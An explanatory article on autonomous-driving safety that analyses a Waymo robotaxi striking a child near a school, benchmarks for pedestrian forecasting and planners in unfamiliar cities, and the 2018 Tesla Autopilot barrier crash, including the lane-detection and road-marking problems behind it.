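At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the car would have stopped about 0.4 metres short of the girl if it had braked fully from the first instant. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, which could erase that thin margin, and Waymo has not published the car's braking data. But a slower car would also have covered less ground before its brakes came on, leaving more room to stop. It would have reached the girl later too. She was running from left to right and had crossed most of the car's width when the robotaxi hit her near its front right headlight, so a short delay might have let her get clear.

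The same reasoning gives a safe speed for any hidden spot. Suppose a person appears at distance D and the car takes τ seconds to begin braking. It travels vτ during the delay and v²/2a while braking. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives the highest speed from which it can stop in time:

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2aD)

| Distance at which the person appears | 0.5 s delay, dry road (7 m/s²) | 1 s delay, dry road (7 m/s²) | 0.5 s delay, slippery road (4 m/s²) |
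|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8.6 mph | 5.7 mph | 7.4 mph |
| 5 m | 12.5 mph | 8.7 mph | 10.4 mph |
| 10 m | 19.8 mph | 15.1 mph | 16.0 mph |

Waymo has not said how far away the girl was when she came into view. If the robotaxi took half a second to start braking, it travelled 3.8 metres in that time, and she was about 7.4 metres ahead when she appeared. The formula then gives a safe speed of just over 16 mph.

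### Planning for someone the car cannot see

While a girl is hidden behind an SUV, the prediction stage has no position or speed for her to start from, so the planner has to allow for her in some other way.

Engineers can program the software to plan for pedestrians it hasn't detected. It identifies the areas hidden from the sensors, places a hypothetical person at the edge of each one, and allows for that person walking or running into the road. The planner keeps the car's speed only if the car could stop before their paths cross or get past before the person reaches its lane.

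Applied strictly, this rule would bring traffic to a crawl. A child could always step out when the car is one metre away, and with a half-second delay a car can only stop within a metre if it is going slower than 4 mph. Engineers therefore have to decide how likely the hypothetical person is and how much risk to accept. In a simple version, the planner chooses the speed v that makes this cost as small as possible:

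cost(v) = c · L/v + p · H(v)

L is the length of the street beside the hidden area, and c is the penalty assigned to each second of travel. p is the chance that somebody steps out, and H(v) is the average harm if they do. A higher p makes a lower speed worthwhile.

Context should change p a great deal. It is tiny beside most parked cars and much larger beside a queue outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Engineers can set a rule for this, such as capping the car's speed near schools at the start and end of the school day. A trained network could also learn to slow down when it sees a crossing guard or children on the pavement. But a network that copies human drivers learns the speeds people chose, and in almost every recording nobody stepped out, so the recordings contain little information about which speeds were too fast.

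The case for slowing near a school at drop-off time is much stronger than the case for slowing everywhere. Passing a 100-metre queue at 12.5 mph instead of 17 mph adds only about 5 seconds. But a robotaxi that drove at 12.5 mph beside every parked car in a city would take twice as long as one driving at 25 mph, and impatient drivers might overtake it dangerously.

The car can also leave more room beside stopped vehicles. If it moves one metre further away, a child running at 3 m/s takes a third of a second longer to reach its path. At 17 mph, that gives the car another 2.5 metres in which to brake. This only works where the street is wide enough and the move doesn't bring the car too close to people on the other side.

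Waymo knew about this hazard long before the crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) lists pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles among the common scenarios that the company carried over from its suburban Phoenix tests to its San Francisco tests. However, these tests measure how well the car responds once another road user has done something surprising, so a car can pass them and still approach hidden areas too fast.

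### Would an attentive human have hit her harder?

Waymo argues that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

The company's reference driver, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), is a mathematical model of a sober person who is already looking at the hazard. Kusano and colleagues describe the model as having two parts, a response time and an evasive manoeuvre.

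Response times are hard to define on real roads because a hazard often develops gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the approach that Waymo uses, which starts the clock when events begin to contradict what a driver expects. The driver then responds as evidence builds up that something needs doing. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

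The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short when a child runs out from behind an SUV and longer when a car drifts slowly out of its lane, so the model driver responds faster to the child. Waymo also lowers the intercept for pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the model driver quicker and harder to beat.

Once the model driver responds, its braking force builds up at a constant rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Kusano and colleagues run the model three times for each scenario (braking, swerving left and swerving right) and keep the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

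The benchmark is demanding in these respects. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. They report that putting the model in place of the driver who had to respond reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% in reconstructions of fatal crashes.

The 14 mph figure doesn't imply a slow human driver either. Braking from 17 mph to 14 mph at 7 m/s² takes 1.3 metres, compared with 3.6 metres for the robotaxi's braking. If both drivers started at 17 mph and braked equally hard, the human would have begun braking about 0.3 seconds later, a plausible delay for an alert person compared with a computer.

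The calculation itself is harder to check. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but its post doesn't name a journal or a paper, so readers can't tell who reviewed it. Everyone who wrote the 2022 description worked for Waymo. Peer review of the general model would also not cover the numbers for this crash, which depend on exactly when the girl came into view. The Robot Report noted that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The NTSB has video from the car and the school, so it could test the figure independently.

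The bigger problem is that neither part of the model determines how fast the modeled human driver is going before the surprise. Waymo's post doesn't state that driver's starting speed, but the phrase "same situation" suggests 17 mph. If so, the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was too fast.

If the robotaxi had been doing 25 mph when the girl appeared 7.4 metres ahead, and had taken half a second to start braking, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. A human who took 0.3 seconds longer to react would have reached her before braking. Waymo could still have said that its car did better than an attentive human, although both would have been driving much too fast for the conditions.

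If the human driver has the same slower reaction time but starts at 13 mph because she has noticed the school and the queue, she stops before reaching the girl. On these assumptions, driving 4 mph slower more than makes up for reacting 0.3 seconds later.

Many drivers would not have been so careful. Anyone driving at the 25 mph limit would probably have hurt the girl far more seriously than the robotaxi did, so Waymo's car may have done better than most people would have, even if a careful driver would have avoided her. The 2023 survey of driver models lists perceiving risk early enough to count as "careful" among the requirements for a reference driver. To meet that requirement here, Waymo would need a model that also chooses its approach speed. Researchers could base one on how fast attentive drivers pass school queues at drop-off time. The robotaxi was going too fast if those drivers typically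 do 12 mph, but was already more cautious than they are if they do 20.

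## Forecasting what people will do: benchmarks that change the place and the crowd

Once a pedestrian is in view, the car has to forecast where she will go. Researchers usually test forecasting networks on scenes from the same dataset as the training scenes. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 use harder tests. ControlledShifts reserves the most unusual scenes in a dataset for testing, and Shift & Drift tests driving software in cities outside its training data.

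### From past positions to several possible paths

A forecaster mainly uses the road user's recent positions, the recent positions of others nearby, and a map. Pedestrian forecasters typically use 3.2 seconds of past movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds, according to *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024).

The forecast is a set of possible paths, each with a probability, because a single path can be badly misleading. If a woman at the kerb is equally likely to wait or to walk four metres into the road, averaging the two outcomes puts her two metres into the road, which is wrong in both cases.

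Researchers score a path by its distance from what the person really did. Write yₜ for the true position at step t, ŷₜ for the forecast position and T for the last step. Then

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) · [ ‖ŷ₁ − y₁‖ + … + ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖ ]

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

When a forecaster offers K paths, the usual score counts only the closest one. This best-of-K rule, written minADE or minFDE, avoids penalising a forecaster for listing a future that could easily have happened. But it also ignores the probabilities. Suppose a woman crosses the road after two forecasters have each offered three paths:

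| Path | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| She waits at the kerb | 90% | 40% |
| She walks along the pavement | 9% | 10% |
| She crosses | 1%, ending 0.2 m from the truth | 50%, ending 0.6 m from the truth |

A's minFDE of 0.2 metres is three times better than B's 0.6, but a planner that ignores paths with a probability below 5% would keep its speed with A's forecast and slow down with B's.

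Navarro and colleagues, who built ControlledShifts, also report a score that uses the probability p of the closest path:

BrierFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

A now scores 0.2 + 0.99² = 1.18 and B scores 0.6 + 0.5² = 0.85, so B ranks ahead of A. The correction is mild because the penalty never exceeds 1. Giving the true path zero probability adds 1 to the score, the same as placing the predicted endpoint one metre further from the true one.

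A's 1% might be correct. To check, researchers would have to collect every case in which A gave 1% and count how many people crossed. But a planner couldn't ignore even a correct 1%, because a fleet that passes 1,000 such people a day would meet about ten who cross. These distance scores also treat an error towards the car's lane the same as an error away from it, and they don't show how the car will drive when it uses the forecasts. One forecasting update, for example, changed how Waymo's cars behaved at stopped school buses.

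### Why pedestrians are harder to forecast than cars

A car doing 30 mph will travel about 6.7 metres in the next half-second, and hard braking would shorten that by less than a metre. A pedestrian, however, can stop or turn round within a single step. Errors in forecasting a pedestrian's position are often small in metres because people walk slowly, but the pedestrian may be only a metre from the car's path.

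A pedestrian's intention is also only partly visible. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the intention to cross, an internal decision, from a forecast that the person will be on the road. People can decide before they move and can change their minds. In a virtual-reality experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 4.6% of the German participants who did not initially head for a zebra crossing switched to it while crossing.

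A model can have high overall accuracy and still do much worse on uncertain cases. The network in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) predicted whether people would cross with 93% accuracy on the full version of JAAD, a dataset of street videos, but with only 74% accuracy on a subset made up mostly of people at or near the road. The full version is easier because it adds many bystanders who are clearly not about to cross.

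Pedestrians also react to the car. A pedestrian may wait if the car keeps its speed and walk if it slows, so the right forecast depends on a choice the car's planner hasn't made yet. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty et al., 2025) compares Indian street scenes with and without such interaction. The mean squared error of SGNet, the most accurate path forecaster tested, was 227 squared pixels without interaction and 581 with it. Some of that rise may be because people who interact with a car are probably closer to its camera, where a step covers more pixels.

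### Holding back the unusual scenes

Navarro and colleagues create a distribution shift without collecting new data. They describe every scene in a dataset by some property, hold back the scenes at one extreme for testing, and train the forecasters on the rest.

Besides the bystander test, which raised the average error by 21%, the benchmark has two other splits. One scores each scene by how much risk it posed to the recording car and holds back the riskiest 15%. The other turns each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs into ten clusters and holds back the most distinctive clusters, which are mostly long, straight roads with few crossing points.

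The table shows how much the best-of-six final error grew between familiar scenes and the held-back ones.

| Model (adjustable numbers) | Random split | Most bystanders | Riskiest scenes | Unusual road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline (0.6 million) | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot (1.5 million) | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer (7.6 million) | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
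| Wayformer (15.1 million) | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR (27.2 million) | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |

All four full models made larger errors on the held-back road layouts, even though these were simpler than the training layouts. The naive baseline, which uses past movement but no map or neighbours, did slightly better on them, so the scenes were probably not harder. The full models seem to have learned something about maps or traffic that didn't apply to the new layouts. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the researchers trained each model only once per split, so small differences may be chance.

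A forecaster can be inaccurate even if its error rises little on riskier scenes. The baseline's error grew by only 3% on the riskiest scenes, but it was 11.3 metres there, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer. Distance error can also understate the danger. On those scenes, the final error grew by an average of 11%, while the share of scenes in which a forecast path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path grew by 26%. Wayformer had the smallest distance error, but its forecasts came that close about twice as often as AutoBot's.

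The results also suggest that AutoBot's probabilities carried no information. Its BrierFDE is about 0.69 higher than its minFDE on every split, which matches the penalty for giving all six paths the same probability, (1 − 1/6)². Wayformer's gap on the random split is 0.49, equivalent to giving the closest path a probability of about 30%.

All the splits centre on the recording car, and the results don't separate pedestrians from vehicles. Researchers need data from more than one country to see how pedestrian forecasts vary by place.

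### Crossing the road in other countries

Zhang and colleagues used an experiment in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across the same virtual street. Cars approached from both sides at 30 km/h. The Japanese participants waited longer than those in Saarbrücken (a median of 12.7 seconds against 9.5 when there was no zebra crossing) and tended to accept larger gaps between cars.

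A network trained on the German participants predicted the gap that Japanese participants would accept almost as accurately as one trained on Japanese participants, with average errors of 1.05 and 1.04 seconds. Forecasts of the whole crossing path transferred less well from Germany to Japan. When the network had only information from before a person stepped into the road, training on Germans instead of Japanese raised its average displacement error on Japanese participants from 0.67 to 0.95 metres. For people who crossed without using the zebra crossing, the error doubled from 0.68 to 1.38 metres. Training on Japanese instead of Germans barely changed the error on German participants.

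Most of the loss in accuracy from transfer disappeared once the forecast could use information from the moment the person entered the road. A random forest, a different type of model, then had an error of 0.46 metres after transfer and 0.42 without it. But the earlier forecast matters most for an approaching car, because it leaves more time to brake. Training random forests on data from both countries together cut the average error of the early forecasts from 0.79 to 0.73 metres, and adding a prediction of whether the person would use the zebra crossing cut it to 0.63.

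Germany and Japan both have orderly traffic, and participants wearing headsets face no risk of injury. Bokkasam and colleagues instead used more than 100 hours of real video from a dense city where many roads lack crosswalks, signals or pavements. They annotated about 5,000 pedestrians and tested eight networks that predict, from half a second of video, whether a person will start to cross one to two seconds later.

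The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen crosser above a randomly chosen non-crosser, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best network on the Indian data, PCPA, scored 0.71, compared with 0.79 on JAAD and 0.86 on PIE, another dataset from streets with signals and crosswalks. A variant called MaskPCPA fell further, from 0.86 on PIE to 0.61 on the Indian data.

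The researchers split the Indian data into training and test sets, so they probably retrained the networks on it. If so, the drop shows that crossings there are harder to predict even with local examples, and a network trained only elsewhere might do worse. PCPA scored higher at places without signals or crosswalks (0.72) than at places with them (0.66), so missing signals don't fully explain the difficulty. Darkness had a larger effect, lowering PCPA's score from 0.74 to 0.65.

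### The freezing robot problem

A forecaster that reports all this uncertainty creates a new problem for the planner. If a pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 0.5 metres per second, her position four seconds ahead is uncertain by about 2 metres. A band that contains her 95% of the time is about 8 metres across, wider than two typical lanes.

The risks also add up over a crowd. If a path has an independent 5% chance of conflict with each of 20 people, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A planner that rejects any path whose risk exceeds a small threshold may reject them all and stay still, although people walk through such crowds every day. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem.

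Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not be enough for a robot to move through a crowd. Suppose three friends are walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. If the planner treats their paths as fixed, it finds no gap and has to stop or swerve, even though the friends would have moved aside. In one of his runs, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

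His answer was to forecast everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's own. In simplified form,

p(all paths) ∝ p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path) × φ

The factor φ is close to 1 when everyone keeps a comfortable distance and close to 0 when any two paths nearly collide. This raises the relative probability of futures in which the friends move apart and the robot passes between them. The planner takes the robot's path from those futures.

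Trautman tested the idea in 488 robot runs through a busy Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, the most complete version did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that modelled no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

The robot was moving among people who could see it and step aside. A child running out from behind an SUV may have no time to make room for a car, so a car can't rely on pedestrians to cooperate. Who gives way also depends on the place. Bokkasam and colleagues show a pedestrian on an Indian street who starts to cross, then holds back while the car drives on. In their example from PIE, the car yields to the pedestrian. A model of cooperation trained on one kind of street could be dangerously wrong on the other.

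*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea of freezing beyond a complete stop to any mismatch in pace between robots and people, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection or a robot merging too fast into a stream of pedestrians. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy. Its software combines predicted danger and its own uncertainty into one number, and an expert takes control when that number passes a threshold. The expert can be a person or another program, but a driverless car has no person on board to take over.

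### Five planners in new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole planners in unfamiliar crowds. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, took five published planners built for nuPlan, a dataset of drives in North America and Singapore. They ran the planners without retraining in 1,182 scenes from Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, Munich, Berlin and San Francisco.

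Drones filmed the new scenes from above, which avoids a problem with most driving datasets. Those datasets come from sensors on a car, which miss whatever is hidden from that car. If a simulated car leaves the recorded route, it may drive through space that looks empty only because the original sensors couldn't see into it.

In each scene, the planner replaced one recorded car and drove for 15 seconds. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort, safety margins and obedience to speed limits, and a serious violation, such as a collision that was the planner's fault, sets it to zero. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers. PLUTO also imitates but adds a layer of rules. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, and PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. These are the results when all other road users repeated their recorded movements:

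| Planner | Familiar cities | New cities | Munich only | New scenes without an at-fault collision | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 89% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 89% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 79% | 49% |
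| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 89% | 39% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 86% | 36% |

The planners' scores were within 10 points of each other in familiar cities but almost 39 points apart in new ones. Much of the loss came from planners failing to move. PlanTF covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only 52% of scenes, which looks very much like freezing. Diffusion Planner moved more but had an at-fault collision in about one in five scenes.

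CaRL also led because it made more progress. It avoided at-fault collisions no more often than the rule-based planner, and less often when the simulator let other vehicles react (84% of scenes against 90%). The overall score supports the researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning coped best, but these figures don't show that it was safer.

In Munich, where interactions with pedestrians dominated the scenes, CaRL's lead over rule-based planning nearly disappeared, although it led by 8 points when other vehicles reacted. In one example, which required a right turn through a dense crowd, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept driving and collided, PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF failed to commit to moving forward.

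Canevaro and colleagues attribute Diffusion Planner's poor score in Munich to pedestrian interactions missing from its training data. That is plausible, but the benchmark changes the streets, crowds, local driving habits and data source at once. PLUTO scored only 11.9 in Sindelfingen, far below its 45.6 in Munich, which suggests that pedestrian interactions were not the only factor. The researchers leave separating these causes to future work.

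They also loosened the scoring for the new cities. For example, a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and come within half a second of a collision instead of one second. Under the original limits, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, mostly because they lost points for manoeuvres that had been safe. The planners would probably have scored lower under those limits too, so the table may understate their decline.

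A second test disturbed the controls. The simulator added random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands, which pushed the car into positions that its training data might not cover and invited the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed. One kind of error was independent at every step. The other drifted, following

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − θxₖΔt + σ√Δt · εₖ

Here xₖ is the error at step k, Δt is the length of a step, and εₖ is a fresh random number. Each step keeps most of the old error and adds a new push. With θ at 2 per second, an error fades over about half a second. At the strongest setting, σ was 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians per second for steering. These were the scores in familiar cities:

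| Planner | No added error | Strong independent errors | Strong drifting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

The drifting errors did more harm even though they were typically only about half as large as the independent ones (their long-run standard deviation is σ/√(2θ), or σ/2). Drifting errors keep pushing the car the same way, whereas independent errors partly cancel out from one step to the next. In one run, the car driven by Diffusion Planner gradually slid out of its lane into oncoming traffic.

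CaRL probably held up better because reinforcement learning let it practise recovering from its own mistakes. But its training reward also closely matched the benchmark's score, which gave it an advantage over planners trained to copy people. The test included only one planner trained with reinforcement learning, so the results can't separate these explanations.

### What the simulations leave out

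In both benchmarks, the software receives a list of objects with positions and categories instead of camera images, so neither tests what happens when a pedestrian's label keeps changing, as Herzberg's did in Tempe. Because the drone films from above, a girl hidden behind an SUV would be on the list before any sensor on the car could detect her, and Canevaro and colleagues do not describe any step that hides her again.

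The simulated pedestrians don't react to the car either, even in the version where other vehicles do. They repeat their recorded movements, so a planner that edges forward, expecting people to step aside, will hit them, while one that waits loses points for progress. The benchmark therefore can't reward the kind of cooperation that Trautman found essential in crowds. The vehicles' reactions are also crude. When the simulator controlled the other vehicles, replaying the human driver's own route produced at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenes.

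All the planners and forecasters were research models, so their scores are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. An end-to-end model that takes camera images as input could not run on these object lists.

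## Mountain View 2018: following worn lane markings into a barrier

The forecasting networks in those benchmarks had a map of the lanes, but many cars on the road have to find the lanes themselves, mainly from the paint. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane where the freeway divided. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and its driver died.

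The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance suite, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Autopilot's cruise control kept to a set speed or followed the car ahead. Autosteer steered by the lane markings and any car ahead.

### Six seconds on Highway 101

The driver was in the second lane from the left, which continued along the highway. The lane to his left was an exit. A gore, a triangle of pavement that traffic isn't supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. White lines 8 inches (20 cm) wide marked the sides of the gore, which widened over 630 feet (192 metres) to about 17.5 feet (5.3 metres) at the barrier.

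The gore's right-hand line was also the left edge of the driver's lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), this line was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the gore's left-hand line was easier to see.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the barrier | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 560 ft | Followed a sedan about 83 ft ahead at 64 to 66 mph, with the cruise control set to 75 mph |
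| 5.9 | 560 ft (171 m) | Steered left towards the gore |
| 3.9 | 375 ft (114 m) | Was fully inside the gore, stopped detecting the sedan and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
| 0 | 0 | Hit the barrier's crash cushion at 70.8 mph |

After leaving its lane, the car had no vehicle ahead to follow, so the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed. By impact, the car had about 31% more kinetic energy than when it stopped following the sedan. The collision warning gave no alert and the emergency brakes didn't activate. Tesla had designed both systems to detect vehicles, and NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicle targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

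The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car swerved. Tesla's engineers surmised that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The car's path is consistent with that explanation. By 3.9 seconds before impact, it was roughly centred between the gore's two lines. If the gore widened evenly, those lines were only about 7 feet (2.2 metres) apart at that point. A lane-keeping system would steer there if it treated the gore as a narrow lane.

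Low sun was also shining towards the camera, slightly from the left. Investigators couldn't determine its effect on the software, but they found people could easily see the lines despite minor glare.

### The driver and the broken crash cushion

An attentive driver would have had time to act. Braking from 65 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 60 metres, so the driver could have braked fully as late as nearly 4 seconds after the swerve and still stopped short of the barrier. The car had steered left in what appears to have been the same place on two earlier days, 27 February and 19 March, and both times he steered it back within two seconds. He texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median there.

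On the morning of the crash, a game was open on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it. Autopilot monitored his attention only by detecting the turning force of his hands on the wheel. On this kind of road, it allowed 3 minutes without that force before the first warning, and it gave no warnings in the last 15 minutes of the drive. The NTSB's probable cause includes the steering error, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot.

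The crash cushion should have folded up and slowed the car gradually, but a Toyota Prius going faster than 75 mph had crushed it 11 days earlier. The Prius driver survived. The highway patrol didn't report the damage, and the state didn't replace the cushion until three days after the Tesla hit it. NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been repaired in time. Human drivers evidently went wrong at this fork too, as vehicles had damaged the cushion at least 12 times since 2006, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit cushion in the district.

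### How software finds a lane

To detect a line, a camera needs some contrast between the paint and the road. Write P for the brightness of the paint, R for the brightness of the road, and G for the stray light that glare adds to both. Then

contrast = (P − R) / (R + G)

A fresh line three times as bright as the road has a contrast of 2. If wear reduces the line to 1.5 times the road's brightness, the contrast falls to 0.5. Glare that adds four times the road's brightness to both the line and the road reduces a fresh line's contrast to 0.4, so glare can do as much harm as worn paint. Wet asphalt acts partly as a mirror, which can hide a line or create a bright streak that resembles one.

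The software then has to detect the markings in the image. Older programs find every sharp edge and look for straight lines among them. In a method called the Hough transform, each edge pixel at position (x, y) votes for all the lines that could pass through it. An angle θ and a distance ρ describe each line:

ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

The method selects the lines with the most votes. A line with half its paint missing gets roughly half as many votes, so the method can select a long tar seam instead. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) notes that these older methods are sensitive to worn markings, shadows and changes in light, and that neural networks are much more robust.

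Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe five families of neural lane detector in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. Depending on the family, a detector labels every pixel as lane or background, finds key points along a marking and joins them, adjusts preset candidate lines, chooses the most likely lane position in each row of the image, or predicts a curve's coefficients. A network can use the rest of the scene to fill gaps in the paint, but it can also mistake a tar seam or the shadow of a railing for a lane line, because both are long, thin and roughly parallel to the road.

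Next, the software needs a curve that extends far enough ahead to steer by. A simple version is

s(d) = a + b·d + c·d²

where s is the line's sideways position at distance d ahead, a is its position beside the car, b is its direction and c describes how sharply it bends. An error of 0.01 in b, or about half a degree, shifts the line by half a metre at a distance of 50 metres, which a car doing 65 mph reaches in 1.7 seconds. Worn paint makes such errors more likely, because the software may have to extend the curve from a few nearby points.

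Old lines that a road crew failed to remove cause trouble even when the software detects and fits every line accurately, because it then has to choose between two plausible lanes, as it does at a fork.

Other evidence can help with that choice, such as a map or the path of the car ahead. One standard way to combine two estimates x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, is

combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

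Suppose the camera software puts the centre of the lane 1 metre to the left, with an assumed error of 0.1 metres. The car ahead is going straight on, and the software treats its path as accurate to 0.5 metres. The combined estimate is 0.96 metres to the left, almost the same as the camera's. If the software had detected the poor paint and raised the camera's assumed error to 1 metre, the combined estimate would have been 0.2 metres to the left.

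These numbers are invented and Tesla's method may have been different, but the sedan ahead of the Tesla at Mountain View did stay in its lane while the Tesla steered left. Autopilot therefore had evidence against steering left, but either gave it too little weight or didn't use it.

Software therefore needs a way to identify when its lane detection is unreliable. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's performance on new roads without human-labelled images. Earlier methods relied on the detector's confidence scores or the lanes it had found, which help little when it finds none. *LanePerf* also uses the whole image.

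### Testing detectors with false and hidden lines

Zhang and colleagues built the LanEvil++ benchmark from simulated roads. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images, then tested them on matching scenes with and without disturbances such as cracks and shadows. A detected lane counted as correct only if more than 85% of its points were within 20 pixels of the true line. The F1 score combines the share of detected lanes that are real with the share of real lanes that the software detects.

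The table shows the average loss across all seven detectors, and the scores of LaneFormer, the most accurate one.

| Disturbance | Average loss in F1 (points) | LaneFormer without it | LaneFormer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks, repair lines, tyre marks and guard rails | 3.9 | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Road users covering the lines | 7.2 | 82.9% | 74.7% |
| Shadows | 12.8 | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| Reflections of sun, streetlights and vehicles | 13.4 | 84.7% | 69.5% |

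Averages hide the worst cases. The mildest of five severity levels cost the detectors 6.9 points, while the most severe cost them 33.9.

Small losses in detection can still lead to bad driving. Zhang and colleagues also ran openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in a closed-loop simulator at up to 45 mph. They counted a failure whenever the car strayed more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. Road damage, the mildest disturbance in the table, caused a failure in 92% of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led the car into a wall.

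The benchmark doesn't simulate worn paint, so it is better evidence on misleading lines than on fading ones. Its images are also simulated, and a detector trained on TuSimple, a set of real highway images, scored 96.8% on TuSimple's own test but 48.3% on LanEvil++. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between their images and real ones as small, but a drop that large suggests that some of the errors come from the simulation's unfamiliar look.

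Production cars make similar mistakes on real roads. Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, compared how cars detected lane markings before and after road crews repainted them, by day and at night. They used the cars' dashboard displays to tell when the software had detected a line. The software sometimes mistook a pavement joint or a raised kerb for a marking, and sometimes lost the line where its type or colour changed or where the lane was unusually wide. One car took 3 seconds to detect the markings again, long enough to travel 87 metres at 65 mph.

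### Better paint

At night, drivers and cameras see road markings mostly because tiny glass beads in the paint send headlight beams back towards the car. This property, called retroreflectivity, is measured in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx). Rain covers the beads with a film of water, and much of the light then bounces away from the car.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has calculated how much retroreflectivity human drivers need:

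| How far ahead the driver can see the line | At 40 mph | At 55 mph | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 29 | 43 | 72 |
| 3 seconds | 51 | 112 | 248 |
| 4 seconds | 102 | 294 | 735 |

At 70 mph, doubling the preview from 2 to 4 seconds requires about ten times as much retroreflectivity. Cameras will have different thresholds from human eyes, but they also receive less light from distant lines. *Effects of Pavement Marking Characteristics on Machine Vision Technology* tested cameras directly, varying the markings' width, colour, and wet and dry retroreflectivity. Its sponsor, Potters Industries, makes glass beads for road markings and so has a commercial interest in the results.

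US lines are generally 4 inches wide, though some are 6, according to FHWA. The newest edition of the national manual on road signs and markings requires highway agencies to maintain a minimum level of retroreflectivity, and includes a part on automated vehicles with advice on markings that suit cameras. MassDOT (2025), the Massachusetts transport department, describes visual inspection as labour-intensive and potentially subjective. In 2025 the Florida Department of Transportation sponsored an evaluation of a possible alternative, a vehicle-mounted device that measures the lines' retroreflectivity, width, colour and contrast in a single pass.

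Better markings also help human drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that wider edge lines reduced several types of non-winter crashes on rural two-lane highways in Illinois, Kansas and Michigan. Highway agencies therefore have a reason to improve markings even if future software can drive without them.

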